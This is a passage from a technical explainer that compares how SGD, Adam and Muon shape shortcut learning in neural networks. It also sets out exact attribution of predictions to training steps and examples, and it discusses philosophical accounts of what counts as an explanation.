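| Gradient descent | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0.5 |
| Adam, first step | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The table gives the distance moved along each feature for a learning rate of 1. Muon moves equally far along both features in both cases. Adam does so only if the features use separate weights, so it does not always move as far along a weak feature as along a strong one.

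### A straight boundary and a bent one

Simplicity bias is an update rule's tendency to learn simple or dominant features first, or to learn only those. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a small artificial task, gradient descent has this bias and sign descent avoids it.

The data are points in a plane, grouped in three round clouds. In one version, the negative class has one cloud, centred at (−0.375, 0), and the positive class has two, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well. The vertical coordinate also helps, because points far above or below the middle are more likely to be positive. The best boundary is therefore a wedge that bends around the negative cloud.

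The network has one hidden layer of neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the two coordinates, or zero if that sum is negative. Half the neurons count towards the positive class and half against it. Training changes only the weights from the coordinates to the neurons.

Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, all neurons turn towards the horizontal axis. The network's output then doesn't depend on the vertical coordinate, and its boundary is a straight vertical line. Under sign descent, the neurons that count against the positive class also end up horizontal, but those that count towards it split between the upward and downward diagonals. This happens because the vertical part of their gradient never vanishes, and the sign rule gives it as much weight as the horizontal part, even if it is much smaller.

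In a very wide network, a quarter of the neurons take each diagonal, so the output after sign descent is proportional to

$$\tfrac14\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\tfrac14\max(0,x_1-x_2)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x_1).$$

Near the boundary this equals $(3x_1+|x_2|)/4$. Its value is positive at the point (−0.05, 0.3), which is closer to the centre of a positive cloud than to the centre of the negative one. The network trained by gradient descent would classify this point as negative because it lies left of the vertical line.

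The proofs assume unlimited data and a loss under which every example keeps influencing training equally, even after the network has learned to classify it. In experiments with ordinary training losses, the boundaries had much the same shapes, but accuracy rose by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in most versions. The contrast is also weaker if the clouds shrink to single points. With the centres given above, Vasudeva and colleagues' formulas then imply that about 15% of the neurons use the vertical coordinate under gradient descent and about 30% under sign descent or Adam.

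### Swapping the colours

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One class contained zeros with a small red patch in the top left corner, and the other contained ones and twos with a green patch, so the digit and the colour each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a network with two layers of weights, once with SGD and once with Adam, and then swapped the colours in the test images.

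A network that used only the colour would get every swapped image wrong. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% of them right, and the one trained with Adam got 86%. So even with SGD, the digit outweighed the patch in about two thirds of the images, but the patch determined many more answers than it did with Adam.

To see how simple the learned rules were, the researchers compared both networks with a linear model trained on the same task. On the test images, the SGD network gave the same answer as the linear model 95.5% of the time, and the Adam network 84% of the time. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that the linear model's accuracy must have been about 70%, slightly above that of the SGD network, and that the Adam network was right in almost every case where it disagreed with the linear model. The Adam network's more complicated boundary therefore improved accuracy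 on these images.

### Features that a network learns but does not use

In a harder test, Vasudeva and colleagues used MNIST-CIFAR, a set of images with a handwritten zero or one in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95% of the training images. The test set had equal numbers of each of the four combinations of digit and vehicle. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer image network, from random weights and averaged the results over five seeds.

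| Optimiser | Worst group | Worst group, digit blacked out | Worst group, last layer retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.81% | 1.66% | 71.04% |
| Adam | 14.17% | 20.63% | 84.66% |

Judging by the first column, the SGD network had learned almost nothing about vehicles, and the Adam network had learned not much more. Blacking out the digit helped little, probably because the networks then gave almost all images the same label.

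The last column comes from last-layer retraining, a method for finding which features a network has learned but doesn't use. The researchers freeze every layer except the last, which turns the values in the final hidden layer into an answer. They then fit a new last layer by logistic regression on images in which all four combinations are equally common, so the digit no longer helps predict the label. Because the other layers haven't changed, they must already have carried the information needed to tell cars from trucks if the retrained network can do so.

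Suppose the final hidden layer represents the digit as +3 or −3 and the vehicle as +1 or −1, and the last layer adds them. If the digit is misleading, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2 and the answer is wrong. Retraining on balanced images would give the digit a weight of about zero, so the vehicle would determine the answer.

After retraining, the SGD network's accuracy in its worst group rose from under 1% to 71%, so the network already had much information about vehicles that its last layer overrode. Its errors alone would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't recognise a truck. The Adam network was still almost 14 points ahead, which suggests that the optimiser affected the earlier layers as well as the last one.

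However, even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, and a new last layer can use it. To find out how much of the 71% came from training, one would have to retrain the last layer of an untrained network for comparison. Retraining the last layer also doesn't always recover the core feature. When the networks were deeper and the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, the SGD network reached only 47.6% after retraining, close to chance, while the Adam network reached 69.1%.

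### A much smaller gap on Waterbirds

The difference between optimisers nearly disappears on real photographs. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which sex is a shortcut for predicting blonde hair. They also used two text datasets: MultiNLI, in which words such as "not" are a shortcut for judging that two sentences contradict, and CivilComments, in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for judging that a comment is toxic. The table gives averages over four runs and the spread between them.

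| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 71.95% ± 0.94 | 73.44% ± 2.57 |
| CelebA | 67.64% ± 3.09 | 68.19% ± 2.66 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38% ± 1.59 | 67.21% ± 1.93 |
| CivilComments | 43.72% ± 4.22 | 69.64% ± 2.18 |

*The Rich and the Simple* describes Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better on these datasets. The figures for the two image datasets don't support this, because the gaps are well within the spread between runs. The gaps may be small because both optimisers started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which gave them many useful features from the start. In MNIST-CIFAR, the networks were trained from scratch.

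The large gaps on text may have little to do with shortcuts. Researchers normally train language networks with Adam because SGD works poorly on them. On CivilComments, SGD was also almost 11 points behind on average over all groups, so it may have trained a worse network overall.

### When the mark is faint

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that simplicity bias can also protect a network from shortcuts. They start from the theory of deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training resembles that of ordinary networks in some ways and is much easier to analyse.

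Suppose the network has two weight matrices and learns to predict several outputs by minimising the squared error. The data then contain several features of different strengths, where a feature's strength $s$ is a singular value of the matrix that relates outputs to inputs. Let $\sigma(t)$ be how much of the feature the network has learned by time $t$, so that it has finished learning the feature when $\sigma=s$. If the weights start close to zero and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, gradient descent with tiny steps follows

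$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma\,(s-\sigma).$$

At first $\sigma$ is tiny, so it grows slowly, at a rate proportional to $s$ and to $\sigma$ itself. This growth compounds, so a strong feature starts growing quickly long before a weak one does. The time to learn a feature is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

For a simplified Muon without momentum, the solution is

$$\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

All features now grow at the same rate until each reaches its full strength, so the weak ones finish first. We compare the two rules for features of strength 3 and 0.5, starting gradient descent at $\sigma=0.001$ for both features.

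| | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the weak feature learned when the strong one is half learned | 0.8% | 100% |
| Share of the strong feature learned when the weak one is half learned | 100% | 8% |

Both results come from earlier research. Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether these results also apply to an ordinary network that recognises digits. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit, so either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to predict the label. They then trained a small network with SGD or Muon and tested it on plain digits and on images with the pixel in another digit's position.

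The SGD network relied on the digits alone for longer. By the end of training, when the two features disagreed, it followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training the SGD network ten times longer did not change this. Fitting a new last layer to each network showed that both had information about both features throughout training, so, as with the cars and trucks, the networks differed in how they used the features.

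The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel and recorded the best accuracy that each network reached on plain digits. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. The same reversal appeared in tests on images with a misleading pixel when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD in the basic version of the task, the opposite of the result with coloured patches.

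### Why the two results are compatible

Both sets of results make sense if gradient descent favours whichever feature dominates early in training. In MNIST-CIFAR that feature is the shortcut, a large, clear digit that is much easier to learn than the difference between a car and a truck. Adam spreads its steps more evenly and so learns more about the vehicle. If the shortcut is a single faint pixel, the digit's shape dominates, so gradient descent learns the shape and hardly uses the pixel, while an optimiser that gives both features equal steps learns the shortcut too.

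The same reversal happens in the bird classifier if we swap the sizes of the cues. With the original sizes, only the sign step classified the waterbird on land correctly. Suppose instead that there is one shape cue of ±1.5 and four background cues of ±0.5, with the same ten training images. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives the shape a weight of 0.75 and each background cue a weight of 0.2. For the waterbird on land, the shape then contributes +1.125 and the background −0.4, so the classifier is right. A sign step of size 0.25 gives +0.375 from the shape and −0.5 from the background, so the classifier is wrong.

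Checking one faint pixel is a simpler rule than recognising a handwritten digit, yet SGD mostly learned the digit. The simplest feature is therefore not always the dominant one. The term "simplicity bias" is a little misleading here, since a feature's strength seems to matter at least as much as its simplicity.

The order of learning does not by itself explain why the finished networks differ. In a deep linear network with squared error, both update rules eventually learn both features completely. A classifier is different because either feature alone is enough to classify the training images correctly. Once one feature does so, the images change the weights less and less, as the matching images did in the bird example, and the other feature has little chance to catch up. This is probably why an early lead lasts, although neither study proves it for the digit networks.

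The two studies disagree less than they might seem to. Vasudeva and colleagues state that a bias towards simple features can help a network on data like its training data, and that they aren't arguing for one optimiser over another. But someone who read only their results could switch to Adam as a general protection against shortcuts, and the faint pixel is a clear case where Adam doesn't protect against them.

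### More features or shared features

Learning many features at once can also affect how well a network handles corrupted images and new tasks. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, on ImageNet with Muon, Adam and SGD, using the same search to choose each optimiser's settings. The networks trained with Muon were consistently more accurate on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD. They again did best when the researchers froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their features for new tasks.

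Ruan and colleagues also give a possible explanation, based on a one-layer classifier in which several classes share one component and each class also has its own. They prove that, at equal training loss, Muon balances these components better than Adam or gradient descent does and separates the classes by a wider margin. Adam's weaker result here fits the example with shared weights, where Adam's first step ignored the weak feature.

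This is good evidence that Muon learns more varied features on a realistic dataset. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because corrupting an image makes every feature harder to see, whereas the patch test keeps the shortcut clear and makes it misleading. A network with many features could resist noise well and still rely on a hospital tag.

Dragutinović and colleagues give an example in which learning everything at once hurts generalisation. They trained a linear network to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly, but the network trained with SGD learned the shared rule and also handled the other 35 combinations, while the one trained with Muon memorised the 14.

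They report a similar failure in a small transformer that continued number sequences, but that result is fragile. SGD also failed to find the common pattern when they changed the loss function, normalised the layers or added the extra layers that most transformers have. So this result, unlike the format task, is weak evidence about networks that people use in practice.

Ruan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the format example. Someone who trains a new linear classifier on a frozen network benefits from having many features to choose from. The format task has no second training stage, so the network itself has to learn that seven input formats represent the same four numbers.

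### Equal errors, different functions

In the digit experiments, the difference between optimisers shows up when the researchers test the networks on swapped colours or misleading pixels. Without such a test, the optimiser may appear not to matter. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Error, Different Function*, using networks that predict how much the share prices of large American companies will fluctuate the next day. This task is regression, not classification, but it allows an unusually careful comparison.

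They trained four types of network with each of SGD, Adam and Muon, repeating each of the twelve combinations thirteen times. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average error, so error alone gives little reason to prefer one optimiser to another.

The researchers then compared the predictions directly on 564,795 test observations. To rule out chance differences, they trained each type of network with each optimiser from the same three sets of starting weights and with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimisers, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer. Across comparisons, predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7%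 of the typical error.

These differences can matter to users. When Cortesi and colleagues sorted shares into portfolios by predicted fluctuation, two simple networks led to similar returns for the risk taken, before trading costs, but one would have required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio per day and the other 10.5%.

The study also computed SHAP values and found that networks trained with different optimisers relied on different parts of the price history. One type of network drew more on the middle of the 100-day history when trained with Muon and more on recent days when trained with Adam. A heatmap or other attribution can therefore depend on the choice of optimiser even when accuracy doesn't.

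Share prices are very noisy, so many different functions fit them about equally well. The effect may be smaller on tasks with clearer answers. Small differences in a classifier's logit also don't change its answer unless the logit crosses zero. But two classifiers with the same test accuracy can differ a lot on images outside the test set.

### Tuning, stopping time and size

A comparison of optimisers is fair only if the researchers tune each one's settings equally well. For Waterbirds, Vasudeva and colleagues used one set of SGD settings from an earlier study but tried four combinations for Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each optimiser, but their Muon program trained some of the digit network's weights with Adam. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at each step) separately for each combination.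 They therefore compared each optimiser together with its settings.

The gap between update rules also depends on the starting weights. In another experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, a network learned a complicated rule from eight on-off inputs while a ninth input served as a shortcut. They highlight a test accuracy of 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam. With three other ways of choosing the starting weights, SGD reached 95.0% to 96.1% and Adam 97.3% to 98.1%. Adam was ahead in all four cases, but its lead was by far the largest in the highlighted one.

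The studies also stop training at different points. Vasudeva and colleagues trained their networks on the images with coloured patches until the training loss reached 0.005, and for Waterbirds they kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The stopping point may matter more than the optimiser. After 300 passes through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 12 points below the SGD result here, although other settings also differed.

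Dragutinović and colleagues compared the networks, each at the point in training when it did best on plain digits. This is a reasonable way to find out what an optimiser can achieve, but a developer who doesn't know about the marked pixel has no plain digits to test on and can't tell when to stop training.

Most of the networks studied are small. The theorems cover networks with one or two layers of weights, and the digit experiments use networks that train within minutes. Ruan and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with full training on ImageNet and language models of up to 354 million weights, but they did not test for planted shortcuts. It remains unclear whether Muon makes a large classifier more or less likely to rely on a hospital tag, and the answer probably depends on how prominent the tag is.

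### A tendency, not one image

The choice of optimiser helps explain why a network tends to rely on colour, but it can't explain on its own why the network misread a particular digit. In the experiment with coloured patches, the SGD network got a third of the swapped images wrong and the Adam network 14%. The SGD network's bias towards the patch was the same for all of them, so we need to look at the images to explain why it got one zero with a green patch right and another wrong. Perhaps the second zero was narrow and looked like a one, so its shape gave little evidence against the colour.

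The accuracies imply that, on at least 19.4% of the swapped images, the network trained with Adam was right and the one trained with SGD was wrong. Switching the optimiser changed the answer on those images, which is a kind of counterfactual test. But this compares only two trained networks, and a different random seed might have changed some of the same answers. To attribute a mistake on one image to the optimiser, we would have to train many networks with each optimiser and check that the answer changes reliably.

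Even then, we would know only that the optimiser made a difference, not how. Two optimisers diverge at the first step, so they compute every later gradient at different weights. To find out how a particular prediction came about, we have to follow the steps of the training run that produced it.

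## Adding up every training step: an exact account of a trained network

Each training step changes a network's output for a given image, so the output at the end of training is the output at the start plus all these changes. This sum explains the output only if we can divide each change among the weights that moved and the training examples that moved them.

### One step

That was easy for the bird classifier, whose logit is a plain sum of products. In a network with more layers, the effect of one weight depends on the others. The smallest example has three weights. It multiplies a shape cue and a background cue by a weight each, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by an output weight $v$:

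$$f=v\,(u_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}}+u_{\text{back}}\,x_{\text{back}}).$$

Each cue is +1 for a waterbird's shape or a water background and −1 for a landbird's shape or a land background. Suppose that partway through training the shape weight is 0, the background weight is 0.5 and the output weight is 1. A waterbird on land then gets a score of 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird.

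The next step uses two training images, a waterbird on water and a landbird on water. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4, applied to half the squared difference between output and label, adds up their pushes:

| Weight | Before | Push from waterbird on water | Push from landbird on water | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Background | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
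| Output | 1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The waterbird on land now gets 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1) = +0.56, so its output has risen by 1.06.

Multiplying each weight's change by the slope of the output at the start of the step gives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3. This overestimates the change in the output because the slopes change during the step. The slopes for the shape, background and output weights go from 1, −1 and −0.5 to 0.8, −0.8 and 0.7. Using their averages over the step, 0.9, −0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.72 + 0.36 − 0.02 = 1.06, which is the exact change.

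This works for any network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. Let $\theta_s$ be the weights before the step and $\theta_{s+1}$ the weights after it, and move from one to the other in a straight line, $\theta_s(t)=\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$. Adding this up from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives

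$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x)-f_{\theta_s}(x)=\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\,dt\right)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s).$$

Integrated gradients uses the same calculation, but moves the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

Since each weight's change is a sum of pushes from the two images, we can also divide the 1.06 between them:

| Weight | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
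| Shape | +0.18 | +0.54 | +0.72 |
| Background | −0.18 | +0.54 | +0.36 |
| Output | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| All three | +0.01 | +1.05 | +1.06 |

### From one step to the path kernel

Adding the identity over all $N$ steps makes the intermediate outputs cancel. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and a single output, this leaves

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_k\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\eta\,a_{s,k}\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\,dt\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s}(x_k).$$

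Here $a_{s,k}$ is the slope of training example $k$'s loss with respect to the network's output for that example. The product of the two gradients is large if the same changes to the weights would raise the outputs for both $x$ and $x_k$, so it measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. Adding up these similarities over the training run gives the path kernel. The formula thus resembles a kernel machine, a predictor that compares a new input with stored training examples and adds up their contributions, weighted by similarity.

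Pedro Domingos published this idea in 2020 in "Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine". His result is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. In 2023 Bell and colleagues made it exact for steps of ordinary size by averaging the gradient along each step, as above. But their formula did not cover the way people usually train networks, with mini-batches, momentum, weight decay and changing learning rates.

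Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, filled this gap for gradient descent with momentum and for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The one-step identity needs no change, because it holds for any update rule. What changes is the way the weight change divides among the examples. Under AdamW, the push from example $k$ at step $s$ is

$$\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k)=\sum_{i=0}^{s}\alpha_{s,i}\,w_{i,k}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\ell_k(\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}+\epsilon},\qquad \alpha_{s,i}=\frac{\alpha_s(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{\,s-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}}.$$

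Here $\ell_k$ is the loss on example $k$, and $w_{i,k}$ is the example's weight in the batch at step $i$, which is zero if the example was not in that batch. The learning rate at step $s$ is $\alpha_s$. The formula sums over earlier steps because AdamW uses a running average of gradients, so an example still affects updates after its batch has passed. With $\beta_1=0.9$, about 10% of this effect comes in the example's own step, 9% in the next step and just over half within the first seven steps. Weight decay changes the weights regardless of the examples, so Eichin and colleagues give it a separate term.

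The total is exact, but dividing it among the examples involves choices. The denominator contains the running average of squared gradients, to which every example contributes. The formula treats this average as fixed, so an example gets no credit for making the steps of other examples larger or smaller. The straight line between the old and new weights is also a choice, as it was for pixels. Eichin and colleagues do not cover Muon, but Muon's step equals the running average of the gradient times another matrix, and treating that matrix as fixed would allow a similar division.

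### A table with a hundred trillion entries

The table for the three-weight network covers one training step, while ExPLAIND defines such a table for the whole run. Each entry is the influence of one training example, through one weight, at one step, on one output for one test image. Eichin and colleagues call this table the tensor of influences, and they get different explanations by adding up different sets of entries.

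| Keep separate | Add up over | What the sums show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | steps and weights | which images moved this prediction |
| Layers | steps and examples | which parts of the network carried the change |
| Steps | weights and examples | when the prediction took shape |
| Steps and layers | examples | which part was changing the prediction at each stage |

The same method can divide the loss, the values inside a layer, or the difference between two class scores. Dividing the difference could address why the network chose "wolf" rather than "husky".

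The full table is enormous. For a run of 1,000 steps, a million weights, 10,000 training examples and 10 outputs, a single test image has

$$10^3\times10^6\times10^4\times10=10^{14}$$

entries. At four bytes each, they fill 400 terabytes. Adding up over the training examples leaves $10^{10}$ entries, or 40 gigabytes, and grouping the weights into ten layers leaves 100,000. Nobody has to compute the full table to get these sums. If only the total over a group of examples matters, a program can add up their gradients first and multiply once.

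Just recording the weights during training takes a lot of storage and time. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, saved every weight update of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The network takes up 129 megabytes and was updated 11,685 times, so the archive took up 1.5 terabytes. Saving the updates made training take about five and a half times as long, and each explanation took ten minutes, most of it spent loading the archive.

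Pfahler and Morik's method is simpler than a path kernel. A layer's weights are its starting weights plus all its updates, so the weighted sums it computes for an image also split into one part per update. This split needs no averaging along the step, but it takes the layer's input from the finished network, so it leaves out how training changed the layers below. Ordinary batches mix classes, so they trained on batches that each contained a single class and mostly traced influence to classes rather than images. For one picture of a truck, the training images of cars had a strong influence on the middle layers.

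The archive was also useful for debugging. In a network that classified protein data, all but the last two layers responded in nearly the same way to every class, which suggested that the network was deeper than necessary. Pfahler and Morik checked this by training a version with one graph layer instead of five. It reached 71% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the original.

### Does the sum come out right?

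A computer can only estimate the average gradient along a step, by averaging the gradients at a number of points. Eichin and colleagues tested how many points their sums needed to reproduce the classifications of three trained networks.

| Network | Task | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9 | cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |
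| Small transformer | addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

The transformer probably needed more points because it trained for 1,939 steps, compared with 20 for the digit network, so small errors had more time to add up.

These results confirm the arithmetic, which the theorem already guarantees, but they do not show that the individual entries are informative, since many other ways of dividing the total would also add up. Eichin and colleagues tested the entries by pruning the digit network. They ranked its weights by influence and, outside the output layer, set all but the highest-ranked to zero. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains after each round. Its outputs also stayed closer to the original network's, although this is less impressive because retraining changes the remaining weights.

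The pruning test is good evidence that the sums over weights are meaningful. The scores measure how changes in a weight moved the predictions during training, and the theorem does not imply that they also predict the effect of deleting that weight.

For the networks in the study, the calculations took about 20 hours on a large graphics processor, while all training and retraining took under five hours on part of a smaller one. For a longer run of the digit network, the sums were still accurate without the 40% of steps that changed the loss least.

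### When a transformer learned to add

Eichin and colleagues used the influence table to study when and where a transformer learned to classify sums by their remainder after division by 113. For example, the correct class for 60 + 70 is 17. By about step 800, the network had memorised nearly all of its 4,000 training examples but was still almost always wrong on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums then rose to 100% by step 1,939. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

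Adding up influences by layer and step suggested three phases of training. While the network memorised its examples, most of the influence passed through the decoder, the last layer, which produces the answer. Then the attention layer, which combines the two numbers, and the layer after it became more influential. In the last phase, weight decay had more influence than the training examples, and the first and last layers adjusted to what the middle layers had learned. Earlier researchers had described this phase as a clean-up in which weight decay removes memorised answers.

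The sums over training examples showed a matching pattern. For the decoder, how much one example influenced another's prediction came to depend on the distance between their sums on a circle of 113 numbers. This pattern became clearer during training, which fits the idea that the network learned the arithmetic and stopped relying on memorised answers.

A layer can have a large influence without the network's progress depending on it. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and the layer after it into a new network and gave all other layers random weights. This network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorising phase. Copying the attention layer alone also worked. So the middle layers contained what a network needs to learn the task quickly. The evidence for the last phase is that putting the final versions of the outer layers into earlier versions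 of the network improved the network's accuracy, while other combinations of layers reduced it.

They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, simulating one training step from each of 37 saved versions. The sums matched the average change in loss to within about a hundredth of a percent. But the 37 simulated steps are a sample, so the method accounts exactly for those steps but not for the model's whole training.

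### Why an exact sum is not a prediction

Removing an example from training can change the output by a different amount than the example's total. In the three-weight network, the landbird on water contributed +1.05 and the waterbird on water +0.01. Leaving out the landbird's total gives an output of −0.5 + 0.01 = −0.49 for the waterbird on land, but running the step with only the waterbird on water gives −0.55. The results differ because the weights move to a different place without the landbird, which also changes the average slopes along the way.

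The runs with and without the landbird differ more at later steps. After the step with both images, the network's output for the waterbird on water is 0.72, which is 0.28 short of its label, so this image still changes the weights. Without the landbird, the output is 0.99 and the image barely changes them. Removing one example therefore alters how much the others change the weights from then on. Each example's total describes the run that took place, in which all the others were present.

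Eichin and colleagues state that their scores are not causal, but they still tested how well the scores predict the results of retraining. On the cats and dogs, with random halves of the training data removed, ExPLAIND had a linear datamodeling score of 0.06, against 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. All three values are so low that they hardly distinguish the methods. On the digits, ExPLAIND did best when only one example in a thousand was removed, but TRAK did better than ExPLAIND when more were removed.

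Their stated reason is that the test measures effects on the average training run, whereas their scores describe one run. This is only part of the reason. MAGIC also describes a single run, yet it predicts retraining well when the seed stays the same because, unlike the path kernel, it accounts for how a change in the data alters later steps.

### Pixels are missing from the table

ExPLAIND does not divide a prediction among the features of the input. In the one-layer bird classifier this would not matter, because each weight belongs to one cue. Its first training step gives a table that contains both the attribution to cues and the attribution to training images of the waterbird on land:

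| Source of the push | Shape | Background | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the nine matching images | +0.05 | −0.1125 | −0.0625 |
| The landbird on water | +0.05 | +0.1125 | +0.1625 |
| All ten images | +0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 |

The last row is the attribution to the input, and the last column is the attribution to the training data. Only the entries inside the table show how much each training image contributed through each feature. All ten images contributed equally through shape, and the landbird on water stands out only because of its background.

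In a deep network, a weight in a late layer does not correspond to any particular part of the picture, so adding up its influences does not reveal whether the snow or the wolf mattered. DualXDA (Yolcu et al., 2025) divides predictions jointly among training examples and input features, but not among weights or training steps. A method that covered all four would produce the full version of the table above, with even more entries than ExPLAIND's.

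Zhang and colleagues, who argue for a unified view of attribution, propose something more modest. They sort methods by technique and by what gets the credit:

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Parts of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove or change something | covering part of a picture | leave-one-out retraining | causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
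| Follow a path | integrated gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Arranging the methods this way helps researchers carry ideas from one kind of method to another. The full version of their table also has gaps. For example, there are methods that learn which input features or parts of the network to mask, but none that learn which training data to mask. However, the results of two methods in the same row need not be sums of the same underlying numbers. For example, SHAP and Data Shapley share a formula, but SHAP measures what happens when features are missing from a finished network's input, while Data Shapley measures what happens when examples are missing from its training.

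### Is a complete record an explanation?

Räz considers whether an output could be explained by its entire history, including the model, its training, the data and how each of these came about. He argues that it could not, because nobody could grasp such a history. The size of the influence table supports his view, since reading its $10^{14}$ entries at one per second would take over three million years.

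He also holds that explanations have to be both true and graspable, and that these aims conflict because simplifying something usually distorts it. The influence table is a partial exception, since the landbird's total of +1.05 is a single number and is as accurate as the entries behind it. But an accurate total can still mislead. In the three-weight example, the waterbird on water has a total of +0.01, which looks like no effect, although it contributed +0.18 through the shape weight and −0.18 through the background weight. Someone still has to decide which differences a total can safely hide.

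According to Räz, a complete description of a classifier contains the answer to every particular question about it. In the influence table, the general results instead depend on the particular ones, because they are sums of them. Adding up influences over all test images shows which layers mattered overall, but the explanation of any one image cannot be recovered from the total.

Some general questions also cannot be answered from the table. A complete record of one run with Adam does not show what Adam tends to do, or what SGD would have done. The theorems on simplified networks address such questions. Räz calls similar results "how-possibly" explanations because they show how a behaviour could arise, but not that it arises that way in real networks.

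### Different people, different questions

Even a short and accurate sum may not answer the person's question. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) sorts questions by the role of the person asking, with an automated loan assessor as his example. The bank clerk who enters the data needs to know what the system does with a given input. The applicant, the manager who decides on the loan and the regulator want to know why the system gives that answer. For Zednik, this means finding the real-world pattern it relies on, such as a link between birthplace and risk. The developers also need to know how the system works inside so they can change it.

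For a chest X-ray classifier, sums over layers would mainly help developers. A patient or regulator would get little from them, because layers do not correspond to anything in a hospital. Sums over training examples would be more useful to them, but only after somebody has recognised what the influential X-rays have in common. Zednik also includes the people whose records the developers used for training. One of them might ask whether their X-ray affected a diagnosis. The answer can depend on whether one uses the exact sum or retrains without the X-ray, because the X-ray may have changed the weights hundreds of times even if the diagnosis would have been the same without it.

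Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes explanations by what they allow someone to change. He names four kinds:

- **Diagnostic** explanations identify what inside the model produced a particular output.
- **Expectation** explanations describe how the model behaves in general.
- **Explication** explanations make an output understandable to a particular person.
- **Role** explanations concern whether the system is suitable for its job.

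Yao argues that none of them can replace the others, although they depend on each other. An explanation that a patient understands is worthless if it misdescribes the model. He compares diagnostic methods to an aircraft's flight recorder, whose data are only the start of an investigation, since the cause of a crash may lie with maintenance or operating procedures. An influence table, like a flight recorder, provides very detailed data. It could help show how a classifier came to depend on chest drains, but not why the hospital used it on patients without drains, or whether anyone should have checked.

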